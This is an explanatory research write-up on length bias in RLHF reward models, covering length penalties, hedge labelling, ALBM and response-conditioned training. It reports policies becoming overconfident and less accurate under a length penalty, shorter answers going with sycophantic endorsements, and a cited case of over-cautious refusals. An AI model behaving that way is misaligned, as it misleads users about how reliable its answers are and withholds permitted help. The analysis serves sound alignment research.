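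## What can go wrong when a reward model stops rewarding length?

A policy that learns to write shorter answers can lose useful words along with the padding. Expressions of doubt are especially at risk because they add length and many reward models already penalise them. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports training runs in which a length penalty shortened a policy's answers, as intended, but also made the policy more confident and less accurate.

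### Shorter answers, higher confidence

The researchers used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted λ/100 points from the reward for every token in an answer. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies with different random seeds at each setting.

They then gave every policy 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and asked it to state how likely its answer was to be correct. A language model graded the answers. The policies also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers many academic subjects.

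| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

AUROC is the probability that a policy's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The fall from 0.72 to 0.65 means confidence became a poorer guide to correctness.

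Confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels without the penalty, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning in general. At λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without the penalty, so the size of the fall is uncertain. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy could be due to chance.

Overconfidence grew mostly because accuracy fell. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and higher stated confidence accounts for the other 0.04.

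The researchers argue that reward models score confident responses higher, and that a length penalty further encourages the policy to drop hedges. This could explain the rise in confidence, but not why the policy got more questions wrong while its MMLU score held steady. They didn't measure whether the penalised policies refused more questions, which could lower accuracy, though they consider this unlikely.

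The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, with answers capped at 256 tokens during training. A length penalty may have different side effects in other settings. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study by Miao and colleagues in which policies trained with a similar penalty began to give over-cautious refusals.

Shorter answers could also be more sycophantic. The researchers analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a dispute. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the prompt. In the GRPO runs, however, the policies didn't become significantly more likely to change their answers when a user objected.

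### Would padded pairs have the same effect?

These runs used an explicit penalty rather than padded training data, so applying their result to padded pairs is an inference. The inference is most plausible for loss labels, which created a penalty of 0.074 points per word in the toy Jupiter example. The explicit penalty in the runs at λ = 8 was 0.08 points per token, or roughly 0.1 per word. Reward models use different scales, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but both penalties apply to useful words as well as padding.

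Tie labels seem safer, but they could still make a policy's answers more confident if the longer ones tend to contain more hedges, as with policies B and C in the four-policy example.

We don't know whether this has already happened. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 methods and found no measurements of confidence in the optimised policy's answers for any of them. The methods include Kim and colleagues' edited pairs, and their policies' answers became about half as long.

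### When should a hedge lose?

Fein and colleagues tested their five reward models on answers that began with a hedge, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained the hedge. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

A developer who labelled every hedged response the loser of its pair would reinforce both preferences. Whenever the base response was wrong, that label would train the reward model to score a confident error above a cautious one, by a widening margin.

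Collecting human votes may not solve the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that human raters also give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty and notice fewer factual errors in assertive text.

Fein and colleagues propose scoring a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a direct wrong one. For questions with known answers, a developer could label the base response as preferred if it is correct and the hedged response as preferred if the base response is wrong.

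This rule would teach a reward model something useful even if it couldn't tell which answers were correct. Suppose that a share p of the base responses to a certain kind of question are correct. The hedged response then wins in a share 1 − p of the pairs, and training reaches its optimum when σ(d) = 1 − p, where d is the hedged response's score minus the base response's score. This gives:

d = log((1 − p)/p)

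| Share of base responses that are correct | Effect of the hedge on the score |
|---|---|
| 95% | −2.94 |
| 80% | −1.39 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | +0.85 |

Hedging would lower the score on questions the policy usually gets right and raise it on questions it usually gets wrong. The base responses should come from the policy, because the probability of a correct answer depends on which model is answering. A developer who thinks a confident error does more harm than a needless hedge could give wrong answers more weight. If wrong answers had four times the weight of right ones, hedging would leave the score unchanged on questions the policy gets right 80% of the time.

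### The same caveat with two different labels

A caveat can be padding after one answer and essential after another. Suppose a user asks whether they can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together, and the base response is:

> Most adults can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together if they keep to the dose on each packet.

An editor adds 17 words:

> Ask a doctor before taking ibuprofen if you have kidney disease or have had a stomach ulcer.

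A careful pharmacist would keep this sentence, because ibuprofen can harm people with these conditions and the user hasn't said whether they have either. The base response doesn't include this warning, so the reward model should score the longer response higher.

Now suppose that the base response had already included a second sentence:

> People with kidney disease or a past stomach ulcer should see a doctor before taking ibuprofen.

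The second base response already tells people with ulcers to see a doctor, so the reader learns nothing new if the editor adds the same caveat to it. The right label is then a tie, or a loss for the longer response if the developer wants to discourage repetition. An annotator can tell the two cases apart by asking whether anyone might act differently without the caveat. Without it, someone with an ulcer might take ibuprofen after reading the first base response.

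Training on both pairs has another advantage, because the reward model can't fit both labels by penalising length or by recognising the caveat's wording. In the toy reward model with a term for recognised padding, the caveat changes the score by aΔc + 17(b + g). The added words are identical, so 17(b + g) is the same in both pairs. The tie label pushes it to zero, so only aΔc, the credit for new content, can make the caveat win in the first pair.

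### Does the right length depend on the request?

One objection to length invariance is that people sometimes want long answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes another correction for length bias, acknowledges that users may explicitly ask for more detail and that human preferences may depend partly on length.

This objection is weaker against tie labels than against methods that remove every correlation between reward and length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* separates qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, from the amount of information in a response, which tends to grow with length. Padding adds length but no information, so a tie label is still right even when a user wants a detailed answer. The exceptions are prompts that set a length or clearly call for a quick reply.

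To handle those cases, a reward model has to take the prompt into account, and some barely do. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* describes six reward models trained on OpenAssistant conversations. When the researchers replaced each prompt with one from another conversation, the models still ranked the two responses in the same order 85% to 90% of the time.

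### Restoring the reward for length when the query calls for it

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, propose adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM). ALBM has the same separate outputs for quality and length as ODIN, but instead of discarding the length output, it restores it with a weight that depends on the prompt:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) · l(x, y)

Here q is the quality output, l is the length output, and the weight w(x) is a third output that the reward model calculates from the prompt alone. Training fits the whole sum to human preferences. The weight can be high for a request that needs a detailed explanation and close to zero for a narrow question, such as what makes garlic spicy.

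Bu and colleagues trained reward models on WebGPT preferences, starting from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. They compared ALBM with ordinary training, length balancing and ODIN. The last column is the simple average of the two error rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Error rate when the shorter answer won | Error rate when the longer answer won | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 41.8% |
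| Length balancing | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 40.8% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | 42.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | 38.5% |

Bu and colleagues call their two groups of comparisons "length-neutral" and "length-sensitive", but the only difference is that the shorter answer won in the first group and the longer answer won in the second. Any shift towards preferring shorter answers will therefore tend to reduce errors in the first group and increase them in the second. The average of the two error rates is more informative, because it would always be 50% for a reward model that looked only at length. By that measure, ODIN did no better than ordinary training, while ALBM did about three points better.

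ALBM was more accurate than length balancing and ODIN in all five combinations of dataset and base model tested, but it beat ordinary training in only two. The best evidence that it adapts to the query comes from a test on four online forums. Human ratings rose with length more strongly on some forums than on others, and ALBM's reliance on length followed these differences more closely than ODIN's or ordinary training's did.

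The researchers also optimised policies with PPO. The ALBM policy's answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. GPT-4o preferred the ALBM policy's answer 37% of the time and the other policy's 28% of the time, and the rest were ties. This evidence is modest because it comes from one training run per method and a judge that may have its own length bias.

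ALBM's length output tracks the number of tokens, so filler would probably raise the reward whenever w(x) is positive. Padded pairs could help fix this. Labeling padded and unpadded answers to open-ended requests as ties would train the reward model not to reward filler on those requests.

A developer could also vary the labels on padded pairs by prompt, using more losses for narrow questions, where extra words are mostly a nuisance, and mainly ties for open-ended requests.

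### Comparing two prompts for the same response

Response-conditioned Bradley-Terry training, the method in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, adds pairs that compare two prompts for one response. Suppose that the preferred answer to the question about Jupiter has 18 words and the rejected answer has 45. The method would add two pairs:

| Response | Prompt that should give it the higher score | Prompt that should give it the lower score |
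|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, 18 words | The question alone | The question plus "Use 10 words or fewer" |
| Rejected answer, 45 words | The question plus "Use 60 words or fewer" | The question alone |

The loss for the first pair is −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x₁, y)), where x is the original prompt and x₁ is the same prompt with a length limit that the preferred answer y breaks. The second pair uses the same formula, but with the limited prompt as the preferred prompt. A script can add the limits, so the method doesn't need a language model for editing, although it roughly doubles the number of training pairs.

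A reward model trained on only the first kind of pair could lower the score whenever the prompt contained a limit, without checking the answer's length. The researchers trained a reward model built on Qwen2-1.5B with each kind alone and with both. Its accuracy was 69.6% with both kinds and 55.6% or 58.8% with only one, depending on which.

A reward model could still fit the new pairs by scoring the answer's quality and ignoring the limit, because a broken limit always comes with a preferred answer and a satisfied limit with a rejected one. Creating both kinds of pair from every answer would remove this shortcut.

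To measure length bias, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each test comparison twice, making the better answer longer in one version and shorter in the other. This penalises a preference for short answers as much as a preference for long ones, so a reward model that relied only on length would score 50%. Across six base models, accuracy was 54% to 61% with ordinary training, 56% to 68% with ODIN and 70% to 73% with the new method.

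It is less clear why the method works. Each new pair compares a response with itself, so in the toy model the content and length terms cancel and the pair does not directly change b. The researchers suggest that training on explicit limits helps the reward model represent length more clearly, which weakens the hidden bias.

They also used the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned reward models to train a smaller policy with PPO. With the new method, the policy's answers were less than half as long as with ordinary training. Its win rate against its starting point was 49.3%, compared with 40.3% for ordinary training and 45.0% for ODIN. All three rates are below 50%, so none of the policies improved on its starting point unless ties were common.

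A developer could apply the same idea to padded pairs by keeping both responses fixed and changing the prompt. The 18-word Jupiter answer and one of its 45-word padded versions would then have three labels:

| Prompt | Label |
|---|---|
| The question alone | Tie |
| The question plus "Use 25 words or fewer" | The base response wins |
| The question plus "Use at least 40 words" | The padded response wins |

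The responses are identical in all three rows, so a reward model has to use the prompt to fit the labels. A fixed penalty on length won't fit them, and neither will recognising the padding. The third label is debatable, because someone who asks for at least 40 words presumably wants 40 useful ones. The developer could add a 45-word answer with more facts about Jupiter and label it as better than the padded response.
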